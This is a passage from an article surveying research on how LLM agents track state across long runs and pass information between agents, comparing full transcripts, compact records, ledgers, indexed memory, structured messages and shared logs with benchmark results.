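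Four reasoning models also coped with more realistic updates in a study by Guo and colleagues. The models had to book venues and schedule meetings after as many as 96 changes to the requirements. They chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other cases were unusable or missing answers rather than bad decisions.

It is less clear whether length alone makes agents less reliable. In the running-total task, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 without any reasoning when their history contained no errors. But a long agent run produces much more text than a hundred short turns.

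Strong models still often fail on one kind of history, a long log of changes from which they must work out the current state. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, many of which moved parcels among 16 slots, and asked which parcel was now in a given slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine more of its responses were cut off at the output limit. When given only the final contents of the slots, both models answered all 40 correctly.

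This final list was much shorter than the log, but small follow-up tests suggest that the task was hard mainly because the model had to work out the answer through a long chain of moves, not because the log was long. Sol answered all four test cases correctly when the researchers canceled every operation but left the log just as long. It also did so when they kept the whole log but inserted a correct list of the slots before the last 512 operations. The models had no tools in this experiment, and a short program could have replayed the log without error.

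### A hundred turns of state tracking

Şenol also tested conversations that keep changing the state of a task. Each turn reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question about the current state. A program computed the correct answer to each question. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues of 100 turns, once with the full history and once with only the new message and an exact state summary from the program.

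With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions don't explain the drop, because accuracy after turn 20 was still only 10% to 14% in dialogues where every question was easy. With the summary, accuracy at that stage of the easy dialogues was 82% to 86%. Across all dialogues, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the summary than with the full history.

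The summary shortened the input, removed the model's own replies and supplied a correct, already computed state, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these changes. A summary that a model writes itself would probably do worse. The models are also old or small, and the reasoning models that handled 256 old values might stay reliable well beyond 20 turns.

A company running such a system wouldn't know the right answers, so Şenol tested whether other signals would reveal the collapse. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity score for its repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and a score for the absence of contradictions fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model with a wrong stock count can reason coherently from it and reach the same wrong answer every time.

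Automatic alarms didn't work either. The main version could not go off before turn 40, long after the collapse, and the decline began at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to compare with. One dialogue also contains too little data to reliably reveal a drop smaller than about 24 points, assuming 80% accuracy, an average over 20 turns and a 5% false-alarm rate. Pooling six dialogues lowers this threshold to about 10 points, so a company with many similar conversations has a better chance of noticing a decline. Measures of the model's uncertainty were not tested here.

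### A robot team with and without its history

In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) tested a newer reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the coordinator of a simulated team of rescue robots. The robots had to find groups of people moving around a town of 100 regions and escort them to safety as fire spread. One version of the coordinator received the full history of its earlier calls, while the other received a state summary that code rebuilt from the current map before each call.

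| | People rescued | Tokens per run | Calls to the coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 83.1% | 1.16 million | 25.8 |
| State summary | 98.1% | 0.41 million | 32.4 |

The summary version used about a third of the tokens, even though it called the model more often. The researchers attribute its better rescue rate to the absence of outdated descriptions, which is plausible in a town where people and fire keep moving. But the rescue rates are averages over five runs with roughly 35 people each, so the gap is about five people per run.

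The summary also needed the right fields, including how long ago the robots had last observed each region. In one example without this field, the coordinator saw that every region had been observed, gave the drones other work and never found the last group of people.

### When removing history also hurts

Huawei's openJiuwen team built an agent that operates desktop applications through screenshots. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they tested it with Claude Opus 5 on 93 tasks that each involved several applications. The agent scored 83.19 out of 93 when it kept the last three screenshots, which is its standard setting, 78.08 when it kept all of them, and 77.08 when it kept only the latest.

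If an agent copying figures from a spreadsheet into a document keeps only the latest screenshot, it can no longer see the spreadsheet when it switches to the document. If it keeps every screenshot, it has to work out which ones are still current. The agent reached the limit of 100 actions on seven tasks when it kept one screenshot and on three when it kept them all. The researchers suggest that, with only one screenshot, it spent actions going back to windows it could no longer see.

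Both reduced versions also lacked the standard agent's state signals, which include its remaining actions, warnings about unsaved work and a repeated briefing on the task. Their absence must explain some of the loss, and possibly most of it. Each version ran only once, so the one-point difference between keeping one screenshot and keeping all of them means little.

All three versions kept command output and file contents in full. The best one therefore combined a long text history, a few recent images and a small state record maintained by code.

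### Which histories do harm

For current models, token count is probably a poor guide to whether a transcript will cause trouble. A better guide is how often the facts in it have changed and whether the latest state is written plainly anywhere. The address for order 7718 changes once in 38 entries, so a capable report agent should have no trouble with the full transcript, where it would also find the request for email. An agent that manages a warehouse through thousands of movements needs a record of where each item is, preferably computed by code.

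Earlier mistakes in a transcript matter most when a model answers without reasoning first. Removing them helps only if what remains is correct, because a wrong entry in a state record can also mislead the next agent. Old material is worth keeping while a later step may still need it, which is one reason the full history sometimes works better when an agent takes over unfinished work. A runtime that discards the transcript has to save that material elsewhere.

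## Replacing the transcript with a compact record

In the 100-turn state-tracking test, the exact summary came from a program that already had the right answers. Şenol advises developers to keep task state outside the transcript, but leaves open whether models can keep and check such a record themselves. *SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) tested whether they can keep one. Its system gives the model no transcript, and only a record that the model updates itself carries over from one step to the next.

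### One step of SKILL.state

At each step the model reads the procedure, which never changes, the current record and the latest observation, such as a tool's result. It returns its reasoning, a patch to the record and one action. Ordinary code does the rest:

```
for each step:
    context = procedure + record + latest_observation
    reasoning, patch, action = call_model(context)
    if patch is invalid: keep the old record and ask again
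    record = merge(record, patch)
    latest_observation = run(action)
    # the reasoning and the previous observation are gone
```

If Σ_t is the record at step t and ΔΣ_t is the patch, the update is

Σ_{t+1} = Σ_t ⊕ ΔΣ_t

where ⊕ overwrites every key that the patch names, deletes keys that the patch sets to null and leaves the others alone. The model can reason at length within a step, but a conclusion survives only if it gets into the patch. People write the schema once for each kind of work. For a set of 100 hacking challenges, five fields were enough: flags found, hypotheses tested, active files, the working directory and a summary of commands.

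Suppose a single agent handles order 7718 this way. The record holds the old address, 9 Elm Road, York, and the latest observation is that the rules allow a change. The model might return this:

```
{
  "state_patch": {
    "change_allowed": true,
    "delivery_address": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds",
    "remaining": ["tell the customer"]
  },
  "action": "change_address 7718 '14 Mill Lane, Leeds'"
}
```

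The code merges the patch before it runs the action. If the order system then returns "order locked, no change made", the record already wrongly gives the Leeds address and no longer lists the change as remaining. The next call includes the error message, so a careful model will notice and try again. But the code doesn't force a retry, and if the agent gives up, the old address is no longer in the record. Badhe and colleagues' warehouse example follows the same sequence. The model requests shipment of an item and, in the same reply, removes the item from its shelf in the record.

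A safer patch would leave the address unchanged and add `"pending": "change_address"`. After the second attempt returned receipt c-5521, the next patch could set the new address, store the receipt and set `pending` to null, which deletes it. SKILL.state allows this, but someone has to specify it in the schema or the instructions.

### The warehouse tests

The main test simulated a warehouse with 500 shelves. At each step, the agent had to store, ship or move the right item in response to an event, such as a delivery, an order or a shelf that needed maintenance. The score was the share of events it handled correctly. Gemini 3 Flash ran five random event sequences of each length under SKILL.state and under three alternatives.

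| | Transcript | Summary plus last three steps | Transcript plus record | Record only (SKILL.state) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 steps | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 200 steps | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Tokens at 200 steps | 2.6 million | 6.2 million | 5.0 million | 0.12 million |

At 200 steps, adding a record to the transcript raised the score by 14 points, and removing the transcript raised it by another 6. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from having a record. Removing the transcript also cut token use to about a fortieth of what the version with both used. That reduction depends on the record staying short, and a record of a warehouse that kept filling up would grow.

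The summary column is a poor test of the summaries people would probably use in practice, because this summary made the context longer. At 200 steps it used 2.4 times as many tokens as the full transcript, and its average prompt was 84,000 characters long, compared with 48,000 for the transcript.

In a fairer comparison, the researchers capped the alternatives at about 1,800 characters per prompt, roughly what SKILL.state uses, and ran 100 steps. The record scored 0.94, compared with 0.52 for the capped summary, 0.22 for a program that deletes low-information words and 0.18 for a window of recent steps. This is good evidence that named fields hold more useful information than prose of the same length, at least in a warehouse, where the state is a list of items and shelves and the person writing the schema knows that beforehand. The researchers didn't test a longer summary of, say, 10,000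 characters, which might have scored much higher than the capped one while still using far fewer tokens than the transcript.

The second simulated environment was a software repository, where merging one change can affect many others. At 100 steps, the record alone scored 0.78, compared with 0.63 for the transcript plus record and 0.53 for the transcript alone. At 25 steps, the record alone scored 0.88, below the 0.94 for the transcript plus record. At 50 steps, the record alone beat the transcript plus record by 12 points in one experiment but by only 2 points in the noise-free runs of another, although the two set-ups look identical. I would therefore not read much into gaps of a few points anywhere in these results.

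Two weaker models gained more than Gemini from dropping the transcript in warehouse runs of up to 50 steps, but not in longer ones. At 50 steps, the record alone beat the transcript plus record by 13 points with Gemma 4 31B and by 14 with Qwen 3 8B. At 100 steps, the gap was only 3 points with Qwen, and Gemma scored 0.42 either way. In 68% of the Gemma errors that the researchers analyzed, the model had lost existing entries while updating the record. A patch should make this unlikely, since it leaves any keys it doesn't include unchanged. But many merges replace whole lists, so a model that omits an item when rewriting `remaining` deletes that task. The shorter list still passes the schema check, and there is no transcript to restore the item from. The other errors were wrong data types (20%) and malformed JSON (12%), both of which code can catch.

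### Noise, outside changes and customer service

Real systems also produce a lot of irrelevant output. In 50-step warehouse runs, the researchers added between 5 and 50 lines of robot and sensor readings to every observation. As the noise increased, the transcript agent's score fell from 0.68 to 0.53, while SKILL.state stayed at 0.97 or above. At the highest noise level, though, the agent with both the transcript and the record also scored 0.98, so an agent can apparently ignore a noisy transcript if it also has a clean record. The summary agent scored 0.96 at that level.

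The next test changed the warehouse without the agent's knowledge, for example by moving an item to another shelf. Once an alert revealed the change, SKILL.state corrected its record immediately, while the other three versions kept acting on the old location for five to eight more steps. The test measures how fast an agent adapts after it has been told of a change, although Badhe and colleagues call these changes silent. A record cannot reflect a change that nobody reports. All four versions failed when a customer's order had been canceled, and in the software repository all four failed when somebody else had closed a pull request.

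τ-bench is the test most like the online shop. In it, an agent must serve simulated customers, use a database and follow company policy.

| Success rate | Transcript | Summary plus last three steps | Transcript plus record | Record only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, retail | 48.2% | 29.9% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| τ-bench, airline | 21.8% | 23.6% | 28.1% | 32.4% |
| Hacking challenges | 43.2% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 54.2% |

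Here dropping the transcript did help, by 4 to 12 points over keeping both the transcript and the record, although the researchers don't report how much these results varied between runs. The token savings were smaller than in the warehouse because customer conversations are much shorter than 200 steps. On retail, SKILL.state used 23% fewer tokens than the transcript agent.

All of these tests had only one agent. They are still partly relevant to multi-agent workflows, because a model without a transcript has to rely on its record as another agent would. Each step is effectively a handoff to an agent with the same instructions and tools. In a multi-agent workflow, agents with other jobs also read the record and may need facts that the writer had no use for. Several agents may also write at the same time. Badhe and colleagues point out that simultaneous writes would need rules for resolving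 conflicts, which SKILL.state doesn't have.

### When a record is enough

It is safe to discard the transcript if the record is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything from the past that bears on future actions. If two histories produce the same record, the right next action must be the same after both. Without a `contact` field, the record of order 7718 isn't sufficient, because it would be the same whether or not the customer asked for email.

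Badhe and colleagues name three situations in which no record of this kind will be sufficient.

- **Nobody knows the right fields in advance.** If the shop asks an agent to find out why parcels go missing, the cause could be the carrier, the packaging or a particular shelf. The agent has to discover which facts matter as it goes.
- **A fact becomes relevant after the agent has discarded it.** A patch can only save what looks useful at the time.
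- **The task is about the history.** An auditor who asks why the address change took two attempts needs the failed one, which the record leaves out.

A developer also needs a way to test whether a particular record is sufficient. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, compare a fixed agent π that reads the full history with the same agent reading a record built by a program φ. Let J be the rate of success. One could demand that the two agents behave alike, which means keeping B(φ) small, where B(φ) adds up the differences between their action probabilities at every step. One could demand only that they succeed equally often. Or one could accept any record with which the agent does no worse than before, within some tolerance. They prove that

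J(π_full) − J(π∘φ) ≤ |J(π_full) − J(π∘φ)| ≤ B(φ)

so a record that passes a stricter demand at a given tolerance also passes the looser ones. They adopt the loosest, because many tasks have several good solutions and an agent with a shorter context may simply take another route.

In their experiments, a record passed if it lowered the success rate by no more than a tenth. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the full history, it must succeed at least 72% of the time with the record. Because this standard uses an average, it can hide consistent failures. Suppose 5% of the shop's customers ask for email. A record that always leaves out that request lowers the success rate by at most 5 percentage points, so it passes even though the agent mishandles those customers' requests every time.

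### Letting code write from receipts

When the acting model writes the record, as in SKILL.state, there is no extra model call, but the model can forget entries or record an action that never succeeded. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses code to write the record instead. A fixed map specifies where the code stores each tool's result, so a lookup of order 7718 goes under `orders.7718`. The code records only successful lookups, so after `change_address` returns "ok", the ledger still contains the old address until the agent looks the order up again. This requires another tool call, but it means every value in the ledger comes from the order system.

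The ledger can't hold the request for email because no tool returned it, so the agent also keeps its transcript. The ledger supplements the transcript with a clean copy of the facts. Code also checks proposed actions against the ledger and blocks those that break certain policy rules.

In tests with three models on four kinds of customer service, the ledger raised the average single-run success rate by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points, and the share of tasks completed in all four runs by 5.6 to 8.3 points. Some of this gain must come from blocking bad actions. But telehealth had no blocking rules, and single-run success there still rose by 7.5 to 10 points, though on only 20 tasks.

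In telecom, single-run success fell with all three models, by 4.4 to 14.3 points. Customers in that test can change settings on their own side, so a ledger that updates only when the agent looks something up may have been out of date. Uddin and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They found that nearly all of the remaining telecom failures were required actions that the agent never took.

### Giving the job to another agent

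In *COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a main agent searches the web and reasons, while a second agent, the Meta-Thinker, watches for loops and dead ends. Whenever the Meta-Thinker intervenes, a Context Manager reads the latest work and its own earlier notes, then writes a new brief on what has worked, what has failed and what is still uncertain. The main agent continues from this brief.

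With Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three roles, the system answered 35.4% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. It answered 26.4% without the Context Manager and 15.2% without the Meta-Thinker. Wan and colleagues write that removing the Context Manager bloats token use, but they report fewer tokens per question without it (156,000) than with it (185,000). Results also depended on which model wrote the briefs. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as Context Manager, accuracy was 31.8% and token use rose to 212,000 per question.

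These models are old, and the benefit may not carry over to new ones. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wang, Peng and Wang (2026) ran COMPASS with GPT-5.6 Luna on three benchmarks. It averaged 22.4%, against 44.5% for a plain agent with no separate context manager. They were comparing COMPASS with their own system, and two of the benchmarks cover planning and software repair, which COMPASS was not designed for. But COMPASS also scored lower than the plain agent on web research, which it was designed for, with 48.1% against 62.4%.

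### Searching for an update program

Chittepu and colleagues had a computer search for the program that writes the record. The program φ is ordinary Python. It takes the old record, the last action and the new observation, and returns the new record:

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})

The search starts from a program that only collects the history. GPT-5.6 Luna proposes changes to a program or combines two programs, and the agent then attempts a set of training tasks using the new program. If the agent fails too often, another call to Luna compares the failed runs with runs that had the full history, identifies what the record was missing and requests a repair. The search allows up to three repairs. Among the programs that preserve enough of the agent's success rate, it prefers those with shorter records.

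The researchers ran a separate search for each of ten kinds of task in two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of school science. On 254 new tasks, repeated three times, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the learned records and 80.2% with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When given a window of recent steps about as long as the record instead, it succeeded 71.9% of the time. The records shortened the model's input by up to 71%, and by 95% in a longer navigation task.

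For two of the ten kinds of task, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps. One required placing two objects instead of one, and the other was an experiment on forces. A compact record may still exist for them, since the search ran for only five or ten rounds, but the result is a reason not to assume that every task has one.

Hiding parts of the record from the agent showed which fields it needed. In tasks that involve cleaning an object and putting it away, hiding the flags for which objects were already clean cut success from 73% to 4%, even though the agent never mentioned those flags in its reasoning. Without them, it found the object, cleaned it and then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. Across all tasks, hiding progress information lowered success by 36 points, while hiding the goal had no effect because it was already in the instructions. So the fields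 that record what is finished deserve the most care, and watching which fields an agent mentions is a bad way to decide what to cut.

Running such a program requires no model calls, but finding it does. For the simplest household task, the search used 2 million tokens to save about 200 per call, so it takes about 10,000 calls to recover them. For the long navigation task, the search used 8.6 million tokens and saves about 1.8 million per attempt, so it takes five attempts. Neither search total includes the hundreds of trial runs. The programs also match exact phrases such as "you arrive at", so a small change in a tool's wording could break them. Changing the model was less of a problem. With Qwen3.5 in place of Luna, runs using the household records scored 1.5 points lower than runs using the full history, again within chance.

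### Keeping old evidence within reach

None of these record writers can save a fact whose importance nobody has noticed yet. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveler who books hotel A for $200 and wants to switch if hotel B gets cheaper. Hotel B later drops to $160, but canceling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. A record written at the time of booking could easily include "hotel A, $200" and omit the fee.

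FlowState keeps the detail of earlier requests but leaves it out of the context until the model asks for it. It stores preferences, tool results, facts about particular things, the agent's judgments and finished work as separate entries, with links between them. When a new request arrives, the context contains an index with a name and a one-line summary for every old entry. In each reply, the model can edit the current request's entries, ask to open old ones and choose an action. The contents of an opened entry arrive with the next call, so the model has to wait if its action depends on them. In the hotel case, the model opens the booking decision and follows the link to the cancellation terms. The model can't edit old entries, so it corrects one by adding a new entry linked to the one it replaces, which keeps the history available to an auditor.

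With DeepSeek V4 Flash on a newer version of τ-bench, FlowState beat the full transcript by 78.0% to 58.0% on airline tasks, using 61% fewer tokens, and by 81.6% to 73.7% on retail tasks, using 22% fewer. It did worse on one measure, action accuracy on retail (85.5% against 90.4%), which is the share of actions in a reference solution that the agent also took. But the final database was correct more often with FlowState (86.0% against 80.7%), so the agent presumably reached some correct results through actions that differed from the reference solution.

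The other benchmark, MemoryArena, consists of linked requests. In its travel tasks, people join a group trip one after another, and their requests depend on what others have already chosen. The agent's plans met 88.4% of the constraints with the full transcript, 91.9% with FlowState, and 25.2% with ZipAct, an earlier method that replaces the history with a compact state and gives the agent no access to the original. FlowState's developers set up ZipAct for this comparison themselves, but the size of the gap suggests that a compact state without the history behind it is a bad fit for tasks that keep referring to earlier choices. Complete success was very rare with every method. FlowState got 2 of 270 trips entirely right, and the full transcript 1. The models ran with reasoning switched off, and reasoning models may do better with the full transcript.

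Li and colleagues also tested a version that showed all old entries in full. On shopping tasks, it used 115 million tokens instead of 45 million and got slightly more subtasks right (44.7% against 42.9%), but completed 5 whole tasks instead of 8. Results were worse when fixed rules wrote the entries at the end of each request, instead of the model updating them as it worked. That version got 32.1% of subtasks right and completed no whole tasks.

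In Adaptive Consistency Graph (ACG), code selects which old evidence the agent sees. ACG stores each piece of evidence in a graph together with the event it came from. Before every decision, code searches the graph twice, once for text similar to the task and once for text similar to the latest event. It takes eight results, alternating between the two lists, adds their neighbors in the graph, and sorts the evidence by the requirement it belongs to. The agent sees at most 5,000 tokens of this evidence. The selection is used for only one decision, but all the evidence stays in the graph for later searches.

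The results depend heavily on the model. On web research, ACG raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 62.4% to 73.5% but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 68.2% to 62.7%. Both models improved at repairing software, by 4.4 and 6.6 points, although Luna needed a median of 29 model calls per task instead of 15. Wang and colleagues didn't test the graph separately from the rest of the system, so its contribution is unclear.

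Either system can miss the cancellation fee. The FlowState agent has to judge from a one-line summary whether an old entry is worth opening. ACG depends on similarity, and a message that hotel B now costs $160 may not look much like hotel A's cancellation terms. But with both systems, a later step can still recover the fee if the agent looks again, whereas under SKILL.state the agent would have to fetch the terms from the hotel again.

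## What agents should tell each other

In a multi-agent workflow, unlike under SKILL.state, the agent that reads a record has a different job from the one that wrote it. The shop's address agent doesn't need to consider how customers like to be contacted, but the report agent that reads its message does. A message can therefore describe the sender's work well and still omit information the receiver needs.

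### Five kinds of message

In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) varied what each agent passed on in two settings, keeping the agents, their order and their tasks fixed. In the split-evidence setting, two agents answer a question that depends on two paragraphs. Each agent gets one of these paragraphs and four irrelevant ones, and they exchange messages for up to eight turns. In the pipeline setting, a planner writes a plan, a critic reviews it, a refiner revises it and a solver answers the question. The questions cover mathematics, science and general knowledge.

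| What the agent passes on | Split evidence | Pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full output, including its reasoning | Expensive, and not the best | The most expensive, and clearly behind the best |
| Concise generation: a reply written with reasoning switched off | Good | Weak |
| Conclusion only | Weak | Fairly good |
| Brief summary in free prose | Good in some runs with the smallest model, worse with larger ones | The same |
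| Artifact only: the bare product, such as a plan or a fact | Often the best score, but about three times the tokens | Good with larger models, weaker with the smallest |

No message type works best in both settings, because the receivers start with different information. In the pipeline, the critic's role already specifies that it will receive a plan and what to do with it, so a conclusion alone is often enough. In the split-evidence setting, an agent has no information about what its partner has read or is still looking for, and a conclusion is hard to use without that context. Sending only the artifact conveys the right facts but omits the remarks that signal the end of a conversation, so the agents keep talking.

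The result for concise generation is harder to interpret because switching off reasoning changes the agent's work as well as its message. The pipeline may have done badly because the plans were worse.

### A record with three fields

Huang and colleagues conclude that a message should update the shared state instead of retelling the sender's reasoning. In their protocol, PACT, every message has three fields. ACTION states what the sender did or what the next agent should do, STATE gives the evidence behind it, and RESULT contains the output itself. If H_t is the shared history at turn t, an ordinary conversation adds the agent's whole output y_t to it. PACT adds

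H_{t+1} = H_t ⊕ Π(y_t, o_t, r_t)

where o_t is what the agent observed, r_t is its role, and Π reduces all of this to the record. The agent can still reason at length, but other agents don't see the reasoning. Here ⊕ appends, whereas in SKILL.state it overwrote old values. If a customer changed the address three times, a PACT history could therefore still contain all four addresses.

The researchers illustrate the protocol with a question about which of two magazines, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*, started first. One agent has found the date of the first magazine. Its free-form message runs to about 480 tokens, including long deliberation about its own paragraph and a chatty note to its partner. The PACT version takes about 40 tokens and looks roughly like this:

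```
ACTION  find out when First for Women was founded
STATE   source paragraph: Arthur's Magazine first appeared in 1844
RESULT  Arthur's Magazine: 1844. Other date still missing.
```

At least 420 of the 480 tokens are reasoning, so deleting the reasoning alone would achieve most of the saving. The fields add an explicit request and link the date to its source.

The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The table gives scores for the smallest and largest models, with average tokens per problem in parentheses. Scores on HotpotQA, one of the two split-evidence tests, measure word overlap between the given and correct answers.

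| | HotpotQA, 8B | HotpotQA, 32B | Pipeline, 8B | Pipeline, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free conversation, full history | 59.5 (9,384) | 50.1 (8,857) | 61.1 (26,884) | 68.0 (32,762) |
| Free text, latest message only | 68.6 (7,281) | 54.2 (5,871) | 67.2 (28,191) | 71.8 (21,939) |
| Debate among four agents | 69.6 (13,520) | 60.3 (12,258) | 69.2 (107,196) | 73.6 (99,676) |
| PACT | 69.9 (6,704) | 61.5 (4,821) | 69.5 (24,187) | 73.7 (19,083) |

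PACT clearly beats free conversation on accuracy and token use. In the pipeline, it is as accurate as debate with about a fifth of the tokens. Compared with the much simpler rule of reading only the latest message, PACT is about two points more accurate in the pipeline and uses 10% to 14% fewer tokens.

All four methods scored lower on HotpotQA with the 32B model than with the 8B model. The score is based on word overlap, which penalizes long answers, so it may partly measure how briefly a model answers.

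PACT's format also differs slightly between the two settings. In the pipeline, the fixed order of roles already conveys much of the action, so the message can contain little more than the artifact. PACT is best understood as a rule about what messages should contain, which people adapt to each workflow.

On HotpotQA with the 8B model, the full record scored 69.9. The score fell to 64.9 without ACTION, 65.2 without STATE and 64.3 with RESULT alone, so removing both fields lowered the score only slightly more than removing either one. A result seems to lose most of its value without its evidence or a statement of what to do with it. Sending only RESULT made messages shorter but increased total token use per problem by 13% compared with the full record.

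*Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically* (Wang, Moriyama and colleagues, 2025) describes TalkHier, an earlier system built on GPT-4o with a similar division. A supervisor sends each team member instructions, the background of the problem and any intermediate output. Members reply without the background because the supervisor already has it. TalkHier averaged 88.4% on five subjects of the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o alone and 83.7% for the best of the other multi-agent systems. It also had a team of evaluators that criticized each answer before another agent revised it, so these scores don't show how much the message structure contributed.

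### The same rule in coding agents

Huang and colleagues also tried PACT in OpenHands and SWE-agent, two widely used programs that let a model repair software. These mostly run a single agent in a long loop, so the messages go from one turn to the next. Before each tool call, the model writes a short block with the action required, the state it has observed and the effect it plans. Code then deletes the rest of the model's earlier prose from the history but keeps every tool call and result. Keeping the results matters because the planned effect is only a prediction, and the results show whether it happened.

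Running Qwen3-14B on 500 real software issues, OpenHands solved 115 with PACT and 97 without it, while SWE-agent solved 121 with it and 128 without. Both differences could be due to chance. The token savings are clearer for SWE-agent, whose input fell from 315 million to 156 million tokens. For OpenHands, the reported tokens per solved issue fell by 10%, but only because it solved more issues. Multiplying tokens per solved issue by the number solved shows that total use rose by about 6%.

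### Prose, tags or JSON

PACT changes both the content and the format of messages. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) comes closer to testing format alone. It kept the task and team fixed and had the agents write in free prose, in text with tags such as [EVIDENCE] and [NEXT], or in JSON with fixed fields. Comparing tags with JSON isolates format best, because both carry the same information, while the prose version can leave out details such as a confidence level or a next step.

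Bai and Shi tested four team arrangements on HotpotQA and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched off. They then used two automatic methods, GEPA and MIPRO, to rewrite the agents' instructions for better performance.

| Average score | Free prose | Tags | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 21.1% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| After tuning with GEPA | 22.8% | 21.0% | 22.1% |
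| After tuning with MIPRO | 21.3% | 23.4% | 24.1% |

Structured messages gain the most from tuning, as Bai and Shi emphasize, but they also start with lower scores. Prose scores highest with the original instructions and after tuning with GEPA, and the structured formats overtake it only after tuning with MIPRO. Tags and JSON differ by about a point or less in every comparison. LiveCodeBench scores move in steps of two points, which suggests that each score is based on about 50 problems, so most of these gaps are within noise.

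In one of the four arrangements, the agents work separately without exchanging messages, and the majority answer wins. Its HotpotQA score before tuning was 28% with prose, 20% with tags and 22% with JSON. If that drop is real, it must come from having to write in the format, since no agent reads another's output. A small model may answer less accurately when it also has to fill in eight fields.

There is little evidence that the next agent understands JSON better than clear prose. The main reason to use fixed fields is that code can use them, for example to reject a record with no receipt. A developer who wants that benefit will probably also need to spend time on the instructions.

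### Messages or a shared store

A message reaches only the agents that somebody sends it to. With a shared store, an agent can publish a finding without knowing who will need it. Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, built a system called DELM around such a store. It has no coordinator that hands out work. Several coding agents run at the same time, each in its own workspace, and share two things:

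- **A log** to which agents only add entries. A FACT entry records a finding and a FAIL entry records an approach that didn't work, both with their scope and evidence. A third kind of entry summarizes a finished subtask.
- **A task queue** that shows which tasks are open, claimed or done, and by whom. The first agent to claim a task gets it.

Entries are short, but an agent can attach files that others open or copy when they need them. Each read returns only the entries added since that agent's last read. Agents don't edit old entries, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a FAIL entry, and the correction follows as a new entry or a new task.

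In one run, four agents were optimizing an optical device. Agent 1 had started adjusting the widths and positions of the device's ports, then saw in the log that agent 3 had just claimed the same work. Agent 1 stopped its search and went back to working on the material pattern.

Mao and colleagues tested DELM on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a command line. With two GPT-6 Astra agents, DELM scored 85.0%, compared with 71.7% for the same model working alone in OpenAI's Codex. With two Claude Opus 5.5 agents, it scored 93.3%, compared with 81.7% for that model working alone in Claude Code. The researchers then removed one mechanism at a time and measured speed relative to the single agent.

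| Two agents | Speed, GPT-6 Astra | Speed, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DELM | 1.54× | 2.02× |
| Agents share only finished subtasks | 0.98× | 0.93× |
| Agents can't see what others are working on | 0.87× | 0.82× |
| Direct messages replace the store | 1.09× | 1.03× |

With direct messages, two agents were barely faster than one. They could exchange findings but had no accumulated record to go back to or correct. Early sharing mattered because an agent whose work depends on another's can start from a rough version instead of waiting for the finished one. The biggest loss came from hiding who was working on what, which made agents duplicate one another's work. None of the five message types in the PACT study addresses this, because they all describe completed work.

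Accuracy fell much less, by at most 3.3 points, so every reduced version still scored well above the single agent. That drop is about two submissions out of 60 (ten tasks, three runs and two submissions per run). The store therefore explains DELM's speed much better than its accuracy, and the ablation doesn't show where the accuracy gain comes from. The researchers also chose tasks that took Codex at least 15 minutes, and coordination may not be worthwhile on shorter ones.

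Reading the store was fairly cheap. The store averaged less than 15,000 tokens by the end of a task, and reads made up 2% to 4% of the cost with Claude and 8% to 18% with GPT-6 Astra. The agents also used updates often. In 80% of 720 recorded runs, an agent imported a newer version of a file it had already copied from another agent.

Four agents finished sooner than two but scored three to four points lower on Terminal-Bench. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to each agent building less of its own solution and taking more from the others, which means one defective part can end up in several submissions.

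A common log can also limit the damage from bad evidence. *Dealog* (Chakraborty, Shekhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system in which five specialized agents communicate only by reading and adding typed entries in a shared log. Ordinary code calls the agents in a fixed order. On clean evidence, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the system was not generally more accurate than other methods. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%, while the accuracy of a version in which one model plans and answers alone fell from 73% to 55%.

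Letting agents see all the evidence seems to be part of what protects the system from corrupted inputs. When they could no longer see all of it, accuracy fell by 3 points on clean inputs and by 8.5 on corrupted ones. A correct figure from a text can override a wrong one from a table, provided that the agent writing the answer sees both. The choice of coordinator also mattered. Accuracy on corrupted inputs was 64% when a model, rather than code, picked the next agent. The amount of protection varies, however. At nominally the same level of corruption, the full system lost 5 points on one set of questions and 12.7 on another.

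### A store in daily use

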